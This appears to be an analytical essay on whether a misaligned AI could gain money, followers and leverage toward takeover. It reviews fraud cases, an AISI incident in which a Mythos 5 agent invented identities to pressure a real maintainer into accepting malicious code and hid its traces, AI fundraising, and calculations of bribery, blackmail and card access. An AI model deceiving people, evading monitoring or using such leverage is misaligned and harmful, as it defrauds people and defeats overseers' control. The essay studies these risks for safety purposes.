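In an advance-fee fraud, the liar promises a large sum and asks the victim to pay a smaller one first, perhaps as a tax or a legal fee. If the liar promises $1 million for a $500 fee, paying can seem worthwhile to a victim who thinks the promise has even a one-in-2,000 chance of being true. When a stranger offers a bribe, a wary person can expose a bluff by asking for a deposit, but the advance-fee fraudster avoids this by getting the victim to pay the deposit.

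A recent variant targets people who have already lost cryptocurrency to a scam. Scammers pose as officials or invent law firms and offer to recover the money. In one scheme, they posed as staff of the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. ASIS International reports more than 10,500 complaints about recovery scams in 2025, with estimated losses of $1.4 billion. The scammers relied on a false identity and on victims who badly wanted to believe them. The victims had neither confirmed that the firm existed nor contacted the agency through its official website.

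False promises seem to bring in more money than false threats. According to the FBI, investment fraud was the costliest type of internet crime that Americans reported in 2025, at $8.6 billion. Impersonating government officials brought in $797.9 million, and extortion wasn't among the ten costliest types. These totals depend on how often criminals tried each method as well as how well it worked, but they suggest that an AI with no money could achieve a lot by promising people money.

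Fraud victims usually think they are making a sensible investment, but the freight clerk would know he was taking a bribe from a criminal, so he is less likely to trust a promise.

### The finance director on the screen

A liar can avoid offering or threatening anything by pretending to be someone the target already obeys. In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received an email that seemed to come from the chief financial officer in Britain. Gangcuangco reports in *Deepfake video conference sees criminals escape with HK$200 million* that the email concerned a "confidential transaction". The employee was suspicious at first, but he then joined a video call with people who appeared to be the chief financial officer and several other colleagues. According to Dezeen, he felt reassured because they "looked and sounded just like colleagues he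 recognized".

Everyone else on the call was a deepfake, an AI-generated imitation of a real person. The employee made 15 transfers to five bank accounts, totalling HK$200 million, or $25.6 million according to Fortune (2024). He discovered the fraud when he raised the matter with headquarters. All the money was gone by the time the police received a report on 29 January (Hong Kong Free Press, 2024).

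The fraudsters had convincing faces and voices, five bank accounts, and some knowledge of who worked with whom. They don't seem to have had any inside access, since Arup said nobody had compromised its internal systems, according to WebJosh's *British engineering giant Arup revealed as $25 million deepfake scam victim*. They also didn't need to bribe the employee to go against his duty, because he thought making the transfers was his duty.

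He acted on his doubts by checking the email against the video call, but the fraudsters had arranged the call, just as a virtual kidnapper supplies the photo that is meant to prove the kidnapping. A check only helps if the liar doesn't control it. If, before the first transfer, he had rung headquarters on a number he already knew, the fraud would probably have failed.

The persuasion experiments left open whether an AI's words could sway anyone when much was at stake. The Arup case shows that deception can, at least when the victim doesn't see the risk. It doesn't show how often, because nobody has counted the finance workers who hung up on similar calls. According to the South China Morning Post, police had never seen a fake video conference used this way in Hong Kong, so the employee had little reason to expect one, whereas companies targeted later will have had more warning.

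### An AI agent with invented supporters

Humans planned all these frauds. In July 2026, an AI agent tried something similar on its own during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents had to solve a cybersecurity challenge, such as finding protected data on a simulated network. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations outside the test.

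Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. A single Mythos 5 agent took most of the 19 as part of one long effort.

This agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, where anyone could read the code and propose changes, but a human maintainer had to approve them. The agent researched the project's maintainers, invented several online identities, and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under another name. It also messaged real people to try to get them to run malicious code.

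The maintainer refused. Separately, a member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment designed to contain such programs. AISI found no evidence that the agents caused any real-world harm.

The agent used no money, and AISI doesn't describe it using any damaging secret. The invented identities were meant to look like independent people who wanted the change, much like the false colleagues on the Arup call. But a maintainer can read the code he is being asked to accept, and the number of people who want it doesn't affect whether it is safe. Someone making a bank transfer can't tell from the transfer itself whether the order behind it is genuine. The freight clerk is in between, since he can look up a licence but may not be able to open the crates.

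AISI asks readers to interpret the incident cautiously. It had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity, so the conditions differed from those of public use. It hadn't told the agents to stay off the wider internet or to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond its intended scope. That mistake doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because agents sometimes behaved this way even when they had what they needed. AISI says it observed only a few events and can't tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

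The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell thinks talk of AI "going rogue" can hide the human decisions behind the incident. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she told Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. That fairly describes the goal, which AISI set. But the agent came up with the part that matters most here, inventing people to deceive a volunteer, without AISI suggesting it.

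It is harder to say whether the agent knew the volunteer was real. In its first account, AISI said the evidence was mixed and it couldn't be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. At one point the agent reasoned that GitHub, the website hosting the project, was probably "genuinely real", but iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the agent seems to have thought the developers were part of the test.

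AISI researchers recreated the situation in simulations to investigate further. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 often decided on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026*). It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said attacking would harm real people. According to The Indian Express's *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, it attacked no less often when the researchers edited its notes to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. Other companies' models showed similar problems to a lesser extent.

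In its own analysis, Anthropic restarted models from a particular point in the original transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack on the project in 83% of these reruns, while three other models did so in 0% to 13%, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

The agent's beliefs matter for judging what Mythos 5 would do outside a test, but less for whether its lies could work, because the maintainer was a real person who had to decide how to respond to the lies whatever the agent believed.

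### Why bluffs run out

A bluff fails if the target checks it, while a real threat can still work. If a helper has a 5% chance each day of discovering the lie, the lie has less than a 5% chance of lasting two months. Bluffs are therefore much better suited to getting one irreversible act, such as a signature or a bank transfer, than to keeping someone's help. An AI that needs people to run a laboratory for a year would have to keep up the lie all year or replace it with something true.

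A second opinion can also defeat a bluff. If a forged order would fool 60% of managers, and a company requires two of them to approve it independently, the order gets through only 36% of the time. But a second manager who approves it because the first one did adds almost no protection.

Deadlines help a liar at first, because they leave the target less time to check. But if a deadline passes and the threat isn't carried out, the target has reason to doubt it. Suppose the clerk thinks there is a 50% chance that the buyer has men and, if she does, a 90% chance that they would burn his van for refusing. He is sure that signing would keep him safe. Losing the van and his tools would cost him $40,000, so refusing carries an expected loss of $18,000. If he refuses anyway and his van is still there on Saturday, the chance that she has men falls to about 9%. If she repeats the threat the following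 week, the expected loss is only about $3,300, well short of the $8,000 gap.

The buyer could avoid this by moving on to another clerk who hasn't heard about the first. Scam farms do much the same by calling strangers. Their lies also rely on a reputation that other people have built. People fear a fake police officer because real ones can arrest them. But the more often liars use that reputation, the less it helps them. If people learn that nine out of ten ransom texts are fake, a typical text can convince them of at most a 10% chance of a real kidnapping, unless something else makes it more convincing.

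India has tried to spread this kind of knowledge through newspaper advertisements, text messages, and recorded warnings that people hear when they make a phone call. The official who spoke to ThePrint credited these campaigns with cutting cases by 86% to 17,264 in 2025, and losses by about two-thirds. The fall in cases is doubtful, because India's Ministry of Home Affairs had already told Parliament about 17,718 incidents in January and February 2025, more than the later figure for the whole year. Officials probably changed what they were counting, which could have affected the figure for losses too.

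### A few successes may be enough

A takeover may still succeed if most of its lies fail. The fraudsters who targeted Arup had to fool only one employee, and the $25.6 million they got would pay for about 1,700 bribes of $15,000. A successful lie can therefore give the liar real leverage, so the next offer doesn't have to be a bluff. AISI also warns that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow because it depended on an alert human, not a technical barrier.

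This reply assumes that failed approaches carry little risk for the AI. Suppose the AI approaches people one at a time, as in the earlier search for an easily persuaded helper. Each approach has a chance *s* of success, here 1%, and a chance *a* of raising an alarm that ends the whole attempt. The chance of getting *k* successes before the first alarm is then (*s*/(*s* + *a*))ᵏ. The table gives this chance for some invented alarm rates.

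| Chance of an alarm on each approach | One success needed | Three needed | Ten needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% | 97% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 91% | 75% | 39% |
| 1% | 50% | 13% | 0.1% |

Scam farms are close to the top row. Most of their calls may fail, but the victims are in another country, and ThePrint reports that arresting a few agents has hardly affected the farms. An AI running on computers that nobody was watching would be similarly hard to stop, and it might not even have staff for the police to arrest.

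An AI on its developer's computers is in a worse position than a human fraudster, because all copies of a model can lose their access over what one copy did. Within an hour of AISI's security alert, staff had ended every run of the evaluation, including those in which the agents had done nothing wrong. They also cut off internal access to the most capable models.

Still, a failure sets the AI back only if someone who can stop it hears about it. The public challenge to the agent's code didn't stop the agent. Staff found out about the fake identities only after AISI's monitoring picked up unusual network traffic on 28 July, three days after the unsanctioned activity began. AISI had no system for watching the agents as they worked, though it is now introducing one. It has also stopped giving agents open internet access by default in its cyber tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment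 of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

Better monitoring may not catch everything. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's after-the-fact monitoring would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in an earlier incident at the company, because the model's invalid reasoning made its actions look justified. Anthropic says its internal systems would have immediately flagged the behaviour in AISI's test, The Indian Express reports. If Anthropic is right, an AI under its control would have few chances to learn from failed lies. The AI would need its first success while people were still watching it, when each failure is most likely to end the attempt.

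## Can persuasion raise the first money and the first followers?

The buyer in the freight office could bribe the clerk even if she started with nothing. She could tell a rich friend about the hospital waiting for the crates, ask him for $15,000 without offering anything in return, and then offer that money to the clerk.

According to the bootstrapping argument, which can also be applied to a person, an AI with no leverage could use persuasion to get a little, then use that leverage to get more. If the argument works, someone describing an AI takeover can include bribes without having to explain separately where the AI got a fortune.

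### Four steps

The argument has four steps, and each needs something different to be true.

| Step | What must be true | One way it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Persuade someone to give | A person with money to spare reads the AI's messages and wants to help | People ignore the messages or report them |
| Hold the gift | The AI can spend the money without anyone's permission | A human operator controls the account |
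| Spend it | Someone useful accepts payment or a bribe | The clerk doesn't trust the buyer to pay |
| Gain more | The spending brings in more than it costs | The money runs out |

Whether a small gift matters depends on the last step, spending the money to raise more. If a $500 gift doubles with each round of spending, it becomes $64,000 after seven rounds. If each round returns 90 cents on the dollar, about $240 is left. Growth also takes time, during which people can intervene. With a 10% chance per round that someone freezes the money or switches off the AI, the doubling fund has about a 48% chance of lasting all seven rounds.

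### The chatbot that became a millionaire

The most famous gift to an AI went to Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posts jokes and musings on the social network X. Andy Ayrey, an artist and web designer in New Zealand, created it. According to The Information's *It's AI! It's Crypto—It's Crypto Meets AI!*, the bot had a few dozen followers when the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen came across it in 2024. He joked with it in public and asked what it wanted. That July, he sent it $50,000 in bitcoin.

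In October, an anonymous developer created a joke cryptocurrency called Goatseus Maximus, or GOAT, inspired by the bot's posts. The bot promoted it, and within ten days all the GOAT in existence was worth over $500 million. The bot's share was worth more than $1 million, according to Agnew, in *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*.

Ayrey was involved throughout the three months or so in which the bot appeared to make a fortune by persuasion. The bot wrote the words that charmed Andreessen, but Ayrey decided which of its words the public saw. He told Agnew that he chose between different continuations of its text. International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding* quotes him as saying that its "tweets are its own", although he checked them before posting. IBM's *AI agents evolve rapidly, challenging human oversight* adds that he decided which people it interacted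 with.

Ayrey also controlled the money. He said publicly that he managed the bot's wallet, and IQ.wiki's *Truth Terminal* explains that the bot could only produce text and memes, so it couldn't create or trade tokens. Jakobson reports in *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI's Future* that Ayrey sold the bot's holdings of another joke currency, Fartcoin.

Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* (2024) argues that Andreessen knew he was giving to Ayrey, and that both men played up the story of an independent AI. In *Truth Terminal*, from Andreessen's own firm, Horowitz and Andreessen (2024) instead describe an "autonomous chatbot" and say Andreessen decided to grant the money to the bot. Whichever account is right, a donor who can see a human owner behind an AI has less to worry about than one who sends money to an AI that nobody controls.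 The gift is therefore weak evidence that a misaligned AI could raise $50,000 for itself.

The million dollars is even weaker evidence. The value of a joke currency is the latest price multiplied by the number of tokens, but a large holder who tries to sell everything will usually push the price down. According to Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal's largest holding*, strangers had sent the wallet over 300 kinds of token, most with no real value, to advertise them to people who looked at the wallet.

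That does show the bot's audience had become valuable. By March 2025, the bot had about 250,000 followers, according to Pirate Wires (2025). Promoters hoped a mention from the bot would raise the price of their tokens, so they had a reason to do it favours.

Ayrey may be the most important person the bot influenced. He told Agnew that its humour had persuaded him "to take actions on its behalf". An AI with a devoted human helper doesn't need its own bank account, because the helper can hold the money. But Ayrey had built the bot and benefited from its fame, so it is hard to say how much he acted because of persuasion.

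### Keeping hold of the money

An AI could try to hold cryptocurrency itself instead of relying on someone like Ayrey. Marino and Juels (2026), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*, point out that banks have to identify their customers and can freeze their accounts, whereas anyone with a pair of cryptographic keys can have a cryptocurrency address without going through a bank. Authorities have more control at the exchanges where people turn cryptocurrency into ordinary money, and the AI would have to use one if the freight clerk wanted dollars.

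An AI that possessed money wouldn't legally own it. An AI agent has no legal personhood and holds no legal title to assets, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenClaw Raises Questions on AI Agents Acting as Trustees*. If somebody took the money, the AI couldn't sue to get it back.

An AI might also lose the money by accident. In February 2026, an AI agent called Lobstar Wilde sent a user tokens that were soon valued at $440,000, according to ForkLog (2026). One observer suggested that it had misread a number and sent 52.439 million tokens instead of 52,439. Over the next few hours, the agent asked people to do things such as throw a stone into a river or write a poem, and it sent some of them tokens worth $500 when they provided a photo or video.

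Lobstar Wilde therefore got as far as spending. But nothing suggests that the agent gained anything from the stones or the poems, so the spending wasn't a step towards a larger fund.

### Two fundraisers in the AI Village

The AI Village is a project that gives AI agents their own computers and streams what they do. In spring 2025, four agents there worked about two hours a day for 30 days to raise money for charity. They raised $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for the Malaria Consortium, or about $8 per agent per hour, before subtracting the cost of running them.

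Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap* describes a good deal of human help for the agents. The organisers supplied the computers, replaced weaker models with better ones, and urged the agents to stop writing so many documents. Members of the public could talk to the agents in a shared chat room. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried to email a donor at an address it had made up, a human had to tell it the address wasn't real.

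The visitors also distracted the agents, persuading them to make computer games, watch cat videos and teach maths in Spanish. Reddit suspended one agent for being a bot. Even so, Claude 3.7 Sonnet set up a donation page, ran a Twitter account and sent out a press release.

The agents raised about $2,000 against a goal of $7,000. Their final appeal, *Last Chance to Make a Difference!*, lists 17 supporters for one charity and nine for the other, so the average gift was about $76. *AI agents raised USD2,000 for EA charities* questions whether the agents' work caused these gifts, and suggests that some people may have donated out of pity.

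A second fundraiser in 2026 is more informative because the organisers removed the public from the chat room. Newer models worked for a similar number of hours and raised only $510. Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, explains that the main donors in 2025 had been people watching the agents, and that fewer people were excited to watch the second time because the novelty had worn off and viewers could no longer join in.

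The agents were more capable in other ways, and made several websites and a promotional video. But they directed most of their promotion at other AIs. Claude Opus, one of the agents, wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments on a small blogging site for agents. GPT-5.4 attracted barely ten followers on Twitter, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet had attracted hundreds a year earlier.

The two fundraisers differed in too many ways to show that better models raise less money, but they suggest that getting people's attention was harder for these agents than writing persuasively. Donors gave through fundraising pages for the charities, so neither fundraiser tested whether people would trust an AI to hold the money.

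Donors don't seem to be put off simply because an AI is asking. In an experiment described in Chicago Booth's *Who's asking?*, 345 people read an appeal for a seriously ill girl and could donate up to 100 tokens, which the researchers later converted into real money. When a human made the appeal, the better of two versions raised an average of 74.7 tokens. When an AI made it, and readers knew it, the better version raised 69.8. But they were giving to a sick child, and an AI that wants money for itself has a harder case to make.

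### 470,000 conversations

In the donation experiment, talking to Claude added an average of 21.3 pence to what people gave. At that rate, raising an extra £100,000 would take about 470,000 conversations.

The typical conversation lasted ten minutes. A person holding them one at a time, without sleeping, would need about nine years. An AI holding 1,000 at once would need a little over three days, if it could find enough people to talk to.

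Finding enough people to talk to would be the hard part. The researchers paid participants about £2 for a ten-minute conversation, on top of the £1 bonus. Repeating this 470,000 times would cost about £1.4 million in pay and bonuses and raise an extra £100,000. An AI with no money would need people to listen for free. Hackenburg and colleagues note that platforms' verification systems could also keep a persuasive AI from reaching people.

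The experiment made giving unusually easy, so the figure of 470,000 isn't a forecast. The money was a small windfall, which people tend to give away more readily than their savings. It went to Save the Children, a charity most British people know and trust. A stranger's appeal for an unfamiliar cause would probably do worse.

The 21.3 pence may also understate what an AI could raise. Nobody could give more than £1, so the experiment couldn't detect anyone who would have given £1,000. In ordinary fundraising, a few large gifts can be worth more than thousands of small ones. If one person in 100,000 gave £50,000, that would add 50 pence to the average conversation, more than twice what Claude's persuasion added. Andreessen's gift was of this kind. The figure also leaves out whatever people would have given without persuasion, which an AI collecting money would keep.

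An AI would need far less than £100,000 for some purposes. At the experimental rate, about 70 conversations would raise £15, roughly what GPT-4 offered the TaskRabbit worker in the 2023 test.

### Followers who bring followers

People can give an AI their time instead of their money. A following keeps growing by itself only if each follower recruits more than one other person on average before losing interest. If ten followers recruit an average of 0.8 people each, and those recruits do the same, the movement will end up with about 50 members in total. At 1.2 recruits each, it will keep growing until it runs out of suitable people.

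Persuading people to agree is a first step towards recruiting them. In Hackenburg and colleagues' opinion experiments, 48% of participants who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to an AI, compared with between 24% and 34% after talking to a human. But none of them had to join anything or recruit a friend. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite earlier work showing that AI's effects on attitudes and behaviour can be unrelated.

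*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, a 2026 essay, looks to history for better evidence. Its author had been arguing with a friend who thought there was something like an efficient market for power, where nobody can make easy profits because other traders have already taken them. If talking were an easy way to win power, the friend argued, ambitious people would already be doing it, and everybody else would have learned to resist.

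The author replied that Hitler, Lenin and Napoleon Bonaparte had won enough power to direct whole countries, and that an AI could help a human proxy do the same. It could back many proxies, drop the ones who failed and concentrate on the ones who made progress.

An obvious objection is that these leaders were lucky, because they lived through wars and economic collapse and relied on organisations and money that other people supplied. The essay argues that Lenin failed for years before a war gave him his chance, and that an AI could also wait for one. It also argues that intense, deliberate ambition must have helped dictators, because it is common among them but rare among people in general.

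Extreme ambition probably did help dictators take power, but it's unclear how much. Suppose one in 10,000 extremely ambitious people becomes a dictator, and nobody else ever does. Every dictator would then be extremely ambitious, but 99.99% of extremely ambitious people would never become dictators. If an AI backed 1,000 of them and their chances were independent, it would have less than a 10% chance of even one success. The chance would be lower still if all 1,000 were waiting for the same crisis, because they would tend to fail together.

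### How Hitler got started

Hitler's early career is a good test because his greatest skill was public speaking. In 1919 he was 30, had never held political office, and had no money except his salary from the German army, which was paying him to report on political groups in Munich. In September the army sent him to a meeting of the German Workers' Party. He joined, and stayed on the army's payroll until the end of March 1920.

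The party was tiny, but it already had a name, a committee and a few dozen members. Hitler's speeches then drew crowds and donations. By his own account in *Mein Kampf*, 111 people came to one of his first public meetings, in October 1919, and the collection raised 300 marks. Four months later, the party drew about 2,000 people to a beer hall. Persuasion could help to fund more persuasion, since money from one audience could go towards hiring the next hall.

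Larger sums came from richer backers. When the party bought a newspaper in December 1920, an army fund provided 60,000 marks, and the writer Dietrich Eckart pledged his own property as security. Hitler had won Eckart over by talking, so a defender of the essay could count Eckart's pledge as persuasion too. But the army was funding right-wing groups for its own reasons, and would be unlikely to have paid for a communist newspaper, however persuasive its editor.

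By November 1923, the Nazi Party had about 55,000 members and its own paramilitary force. It tried to seize power in Munich that month, but the police stopped it. In the national election of May 1928, it won 2.6% of the vote.

After the world economy collapsed, the party won 18.3% of the vote in September 1930 and 37.3% in July 1932. Some German states had banned Hitler from speaking in public for part of the 1920s, which may have held the party back, and its organisation had improved since. Even so, he had already been in politics for years by 1928, and it is hard to believe that he became seven times as persuasive in the next two. The slump gave him a much more receptive audience.

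Hitler never won a majority in a free election. President Hindenburg appointed him chancellor in January 1933, after conservative politicians who thought they could control him argued for it. By then Hitler led the largest party in parliament and had hundreds of thousands of men in uniform.

His career supports the essay's claim that a persuasive person can start with very little. It also supports the reply, because the army's money and the slump helped him in ways his speeches couldn't. The essay expects AI to cause its own crises, such as mass unemployment, so the next persuasive leader may soon find a receptive audience.

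Waiting is riskier for an AI than it was for Hitler or Lenin, though. Lenin waited out many of his failures in exile, and Hitler was out of prison by the end of 1924, little more than a year after trying to overthrow the government. A developer that caught its AI organising a coup would probably not give it another chance.

The essay also suggests a quicker route: persuading the head of an AI company, who could give the AI access to the company's software and its hundreds of millions of users. It argues that company heads are easy targets because they already expect AI to turn out well and are proud of what they have built. This would need only one convert instead of a mass movement. But the essay's evidence is impressions of a few executives, and an executive's colleagues may object.

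One reader of the essay imagined a smaller case, in which several talented people like and trust an AI that helps them work together. Five such people might achieve more for it than 5,000 casual admirers. But the same reader had noticed that the security experts and engineers who would be most useful seemed surprisingly resistant to getting attached to chatbots.

### The point where words become leverage

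Persuasion alone gets the buyer $15,000 from her friend. She can then offer it to the clerk on condition that he signs, so *B* in the compliance condition is no longer zero. Persuasion has given her leverage, because she now has something she can give or withhold, and it doesn't matter to the clerk how she got it.

Followers turn into leverage in a similar way. If an AI could credibly tell a company that the AI's followers would cancel their subscriptions unless the company did what it asked, it would be making a threat. Nobody has shown that GPT-4o could direct the people who campaigned for it. Truth Terminal's audience was already close to being leverage when promoters began sending the bot tokens in the hope of a mention. Ayrey decided what the bot posted, so most of that leverage was his.

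One plan can contain several kinds of influence, because whether a later step counts as persuasion depends on who is being influenced. Hitler's speeches persuaded voters, but the politicians who bargained with him in 1933 also had to consider his party's votes in parliament and his men on the streets.

The hardest case is a follower who bribes the clerk with her own money because an AI has convinced her that the cause is good. The clerk is taking a bribe, but the AI has used only persuasion. Because it never holds the money, it can skip the step that Truth Terminal failed, but it depends on the follower. If she changes her mind, it loses her help and her money at once.

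## What leverage does a deployed AI already hold?

The buyer in the freight office needed a rich friend to get her first $15,000, but an AI agent working in the same office might already have a company card and access to the clerk's email. The main reply to the charge that takeover stories hide their assumptions is that no real AI system starts with words alone. Users hand over money and secrets to get their work done, so a story can fairly give its AI some of either.

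*Memetic Judo #2* is a forum post that answers people who think an AI without a body is harmless. It suggests that an AI could get people to run it voluntarily by being extremely useful, perhaps as a personal assistant or management software. Its users would then supply its computing power for free. The AI could also earn wages from remote work, as Sable does.

Agents can already do much more than send messages. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, examined 177,436 publicly available tools for agents. Tools that let an agent act, for example by editing a file or sending an email, rose from 27% to 65% of downloads between November 2024 and February 2026. The rest only let an agent read or analyse information. Downloads don't show how often agents use a tool, but they suggest people increasingly want agents to do things for them.

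### Work that people pay for

An AI's most obvious asset is its labour. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports how agents performed on real freelance projects, such as floor plans and animated advertisements. Human judges compared each result with a professional's work. When the test began, the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects. Less than a year later, Anthropic's Fable 5 did so on 15.8%.

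That isn't yet a reliable income. The testers let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each project. Suppose it took on 100 projects that each paid $200, and spent an average of $50 per project. About 16 clients would accept the work and pay $3,200 in total, but the computing would cost $5,000. The AI would do better if it chose only jobs it was good at, or if somebody else paid for the computing, as companies that use agents already do.

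Results on office work are similarly mixed. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on tasks that staff at the research organisation Epoch AI do regularly, and the best two scored 65% on average. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of six models, including two newer ones, met Epoch's standard for an employee. But people pay for help that falls short of that standard. Anthropic estimates that the typical task people gave its coding agent, Claude Code, rose in value by about 25% between October 2025 and April 2026, based on pay for similar freelance jobs.

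An AI could bribe someone whose help it wants by doing work for them. If it works for a customer, the fee normally goes to whoever runs the AI. An AI could also threaten to stop working until it got what it wanted. Claude Code's users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, so a refusal to work would hurt them. But they could switch to a rival's agent, and the AI's developer would probably treat the refusal as a fault to fix.

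### Cards, budgets and wallets

An AI can pay people most easily with money, and agents are getting more ways to spend it. By Stein's count, the number of public tool servers that could make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. The American broker Robinhood began letting agents trade and shop with a virtual card on customers' behalf (Roberts, 2026, *Robinhood launches agentic trading, announces credit card for AI agents*). The Miami Herald reports that another company, Meow, lets agents open accounts, issue cards and send money.

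The sums that AI agents can be shown to control are still small. The clearest records come from x402, a standard that lets software pay for online services automatically with cryptocurrency. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, Hodge (2026) found about $52.7 million in x402 payments on three blockchains since May 2025. After he removed self-payments and other suspicious flows, $25.6 million remained. Ordinary scripts can make the same payments as agents, so he estimated the agents' share with a loose test and a strict one, and got a range of 0.6% to 7.5%, or about $154,000 to $1.9 million.

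Other counts of x402 vary widely. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* puts the total at about $15 million after adjustments, while the Miami Herald repeats a figure of $600 million. The larger figure is weak evidence that agents spend much, since Bitquery, which also analyses blockchain records, found that nine-tenths of the money "never goes near an agent". Hodge puts the agents' own spending at roughly $5,000 to $11,000 a month, which wouldn't fund much bribery. These figures leave out purchases by card.

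Cryptocurrency could also ease the clerk's worry that the buyer would disappear without paying. As Marino and Juels explain, a smart contract is a program on a blockchain that can hold money and release it automatically once a condition is met. Nobody has to trust the person who set it up, so *b* could be close to 1 even if the clerk had never heard of the buyer. But the program can't detect a signature in a freight office, so the clerk and the buyer would still need a middleman to report it.

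Theft by computer intrusion is another source of money that involves no persuasion, and AI agents breached real organisations in 2026.

### Secrets in the mailbox

An agent often needs to read confidential material to be useful. For example, CFOtech describes expense software that searches a linked Gmail inbox for receipts. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled nearly a million agent actions, which included monitoring business email and retrieving patients' medical records, although some of these may have been tests. People also volunteer secrets. In one of the flattery experiments, 800 people told GPT-4o about a quarrel from their own lives.

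An AI that knows a damaging secret can threaten to reveal it, as many models did in the artificial setting of the blackmail experiments. It can also offer a secret as a bribe to someone who wants it, as a rival firm might want a customer list.

Blackmail, though, requires a secret about someone the AI needs. Suppose AI assistants handle email for one in 20 people, and one in ten of those mailboxes contains something serious enough for blackmail. Each person then has a 0.5% chance of being vulnerable. If only 20 people could release the shipment, there is about a 10% chance that at least one is vulnerable. If 1,000 people could do it, the chance is over 99%. Widespread use of AI assistants therefore helps a blackmailing AI most when many people could give it what it wants. The copy that reads the secret would also have to realise that the secret mattered, or pass it to a copy that would.

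### A record of good advice

An assistant that has given the clerk good advice for a year can't use that record to bribe or hurt him. The record only gives him a reason to believe what the assistant tells him next, though that can still be very useful. The clerk could check the buyer's claim that the licence was a formality. But if he checks by asking his assistant, and the assistant is lying too, his best defence has failed.

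There is little good evidence about this kind of trust. The most relevant comes from Anthropic's study of how people supervise Claude Code. New users let it work without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Some experienced users may only have changed a default setting they found annoying, and people who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it long before then.

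Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users. They seem to have stopped checking every step in advance and started watching for mistakes. This works well for code, which people can run and test, but it would work less well for advice about whether to sign a form, because the clerk might not discover a mistake until the crates had gone.

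A year of good advice, like a record of kept promises, is weak evidence of good intentions. The clerk might start out thinking there is a 10% chance that his assistant would deceive him when enough was at stake. If a deceptive assistant would advise him equally well until then, the year of good advice should leave his estimate at 10%, though he will probably feel safer every month.

### The company card

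The argument against a deployed AI having much leverage is that its holdings belong to other people, who can record how it uses them and take them away. A bribe or threat also reveals what the AI is trying to do, at least to the person who receives it.

Some deployed agents can already spend money. *Agent cards*, from the American financial technology company Mercury, describes a virtual card that a business's agent can use by itself to buy things online. Only a human can create the card, set its limit or unfreeze it, and the agent loses the card as soon as the company freezes it. Mercury records the amount, date and merchant for each purchase. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Just Got Their Own Company Credit Cards* compares the agent to a new employee with its own spending limits and audit trail.

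Suppose the freight company gives its agent one of these cards with a limit of $500 a month. The agent has access to the money, meaning it can spend it for as long as the company allows. It would have control only if it could keep spending after the company wanted it to stop. One way to tell the difference is to ask what the agent would have left an hour after the company found out what it was doing. An agent with this card would have nothing left, so it has access but not control.

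Access to a company's money is enough for many purposes. At the median price on RentAHuman, $500 would pay for 20 errands. It might also cover the laboratory bill that Yudkowsky's first story leaves unexplained. A shop has little reason to question a valid company card, and the company is responsible for what its agent buys, so the company would have to notice an odd purchase among the ordinary ones.

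A bribe is much harder. The clerk needs more than $8,000, and the agent's unused monthly limit doesn't carry over. The agent could promise him $500 a month for as long as the card works, if it found something to buy that he wanted. But if there is a 20% chance each month that someone freezes the card before he gets his payment, he can expect only four payments on average. The promise is then worth $2,000 to him, even if he trusts the agent completely. If the agent controlled an income of $500 a month that nobody could freeze, it could give him more than $8,000 in 17 payments.

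The risk would probably be higher than 20%, because the clerk might report the offer and the payments would appear in the company's records. Threatening him with a secret from his email would be just as risky. After a single complaint, the company could freeze the card and close the mailbox, and the developer might withdraw the model from every other customer, so the AI would be risking all its access for one signature.

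An agent is supposed to buy ordinary things and give advice, so doing either doesn't carry the same risk of exposure as bribery or blackmail. A misaligned AI could use its employer's money to hire a courier, or use a clerk's trust to mislead him, without anyone learning what it wanted. Its resources are therefore more useful for those purposes than for bribes and blackmail.

### When access becomes control

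Some arrangements give agents more control over spending than Mercury's card does. Anthropic's *Privacy.com* describes a connector between the Claude chatbot and a virtual card service, and lists tools for creating a card, changing its spending limit and unpausing it. If the owner paused a card, an agent with these tools might be able to unpause it. To be sure of stopping the spending, the owner would also have to disconnect the agent.

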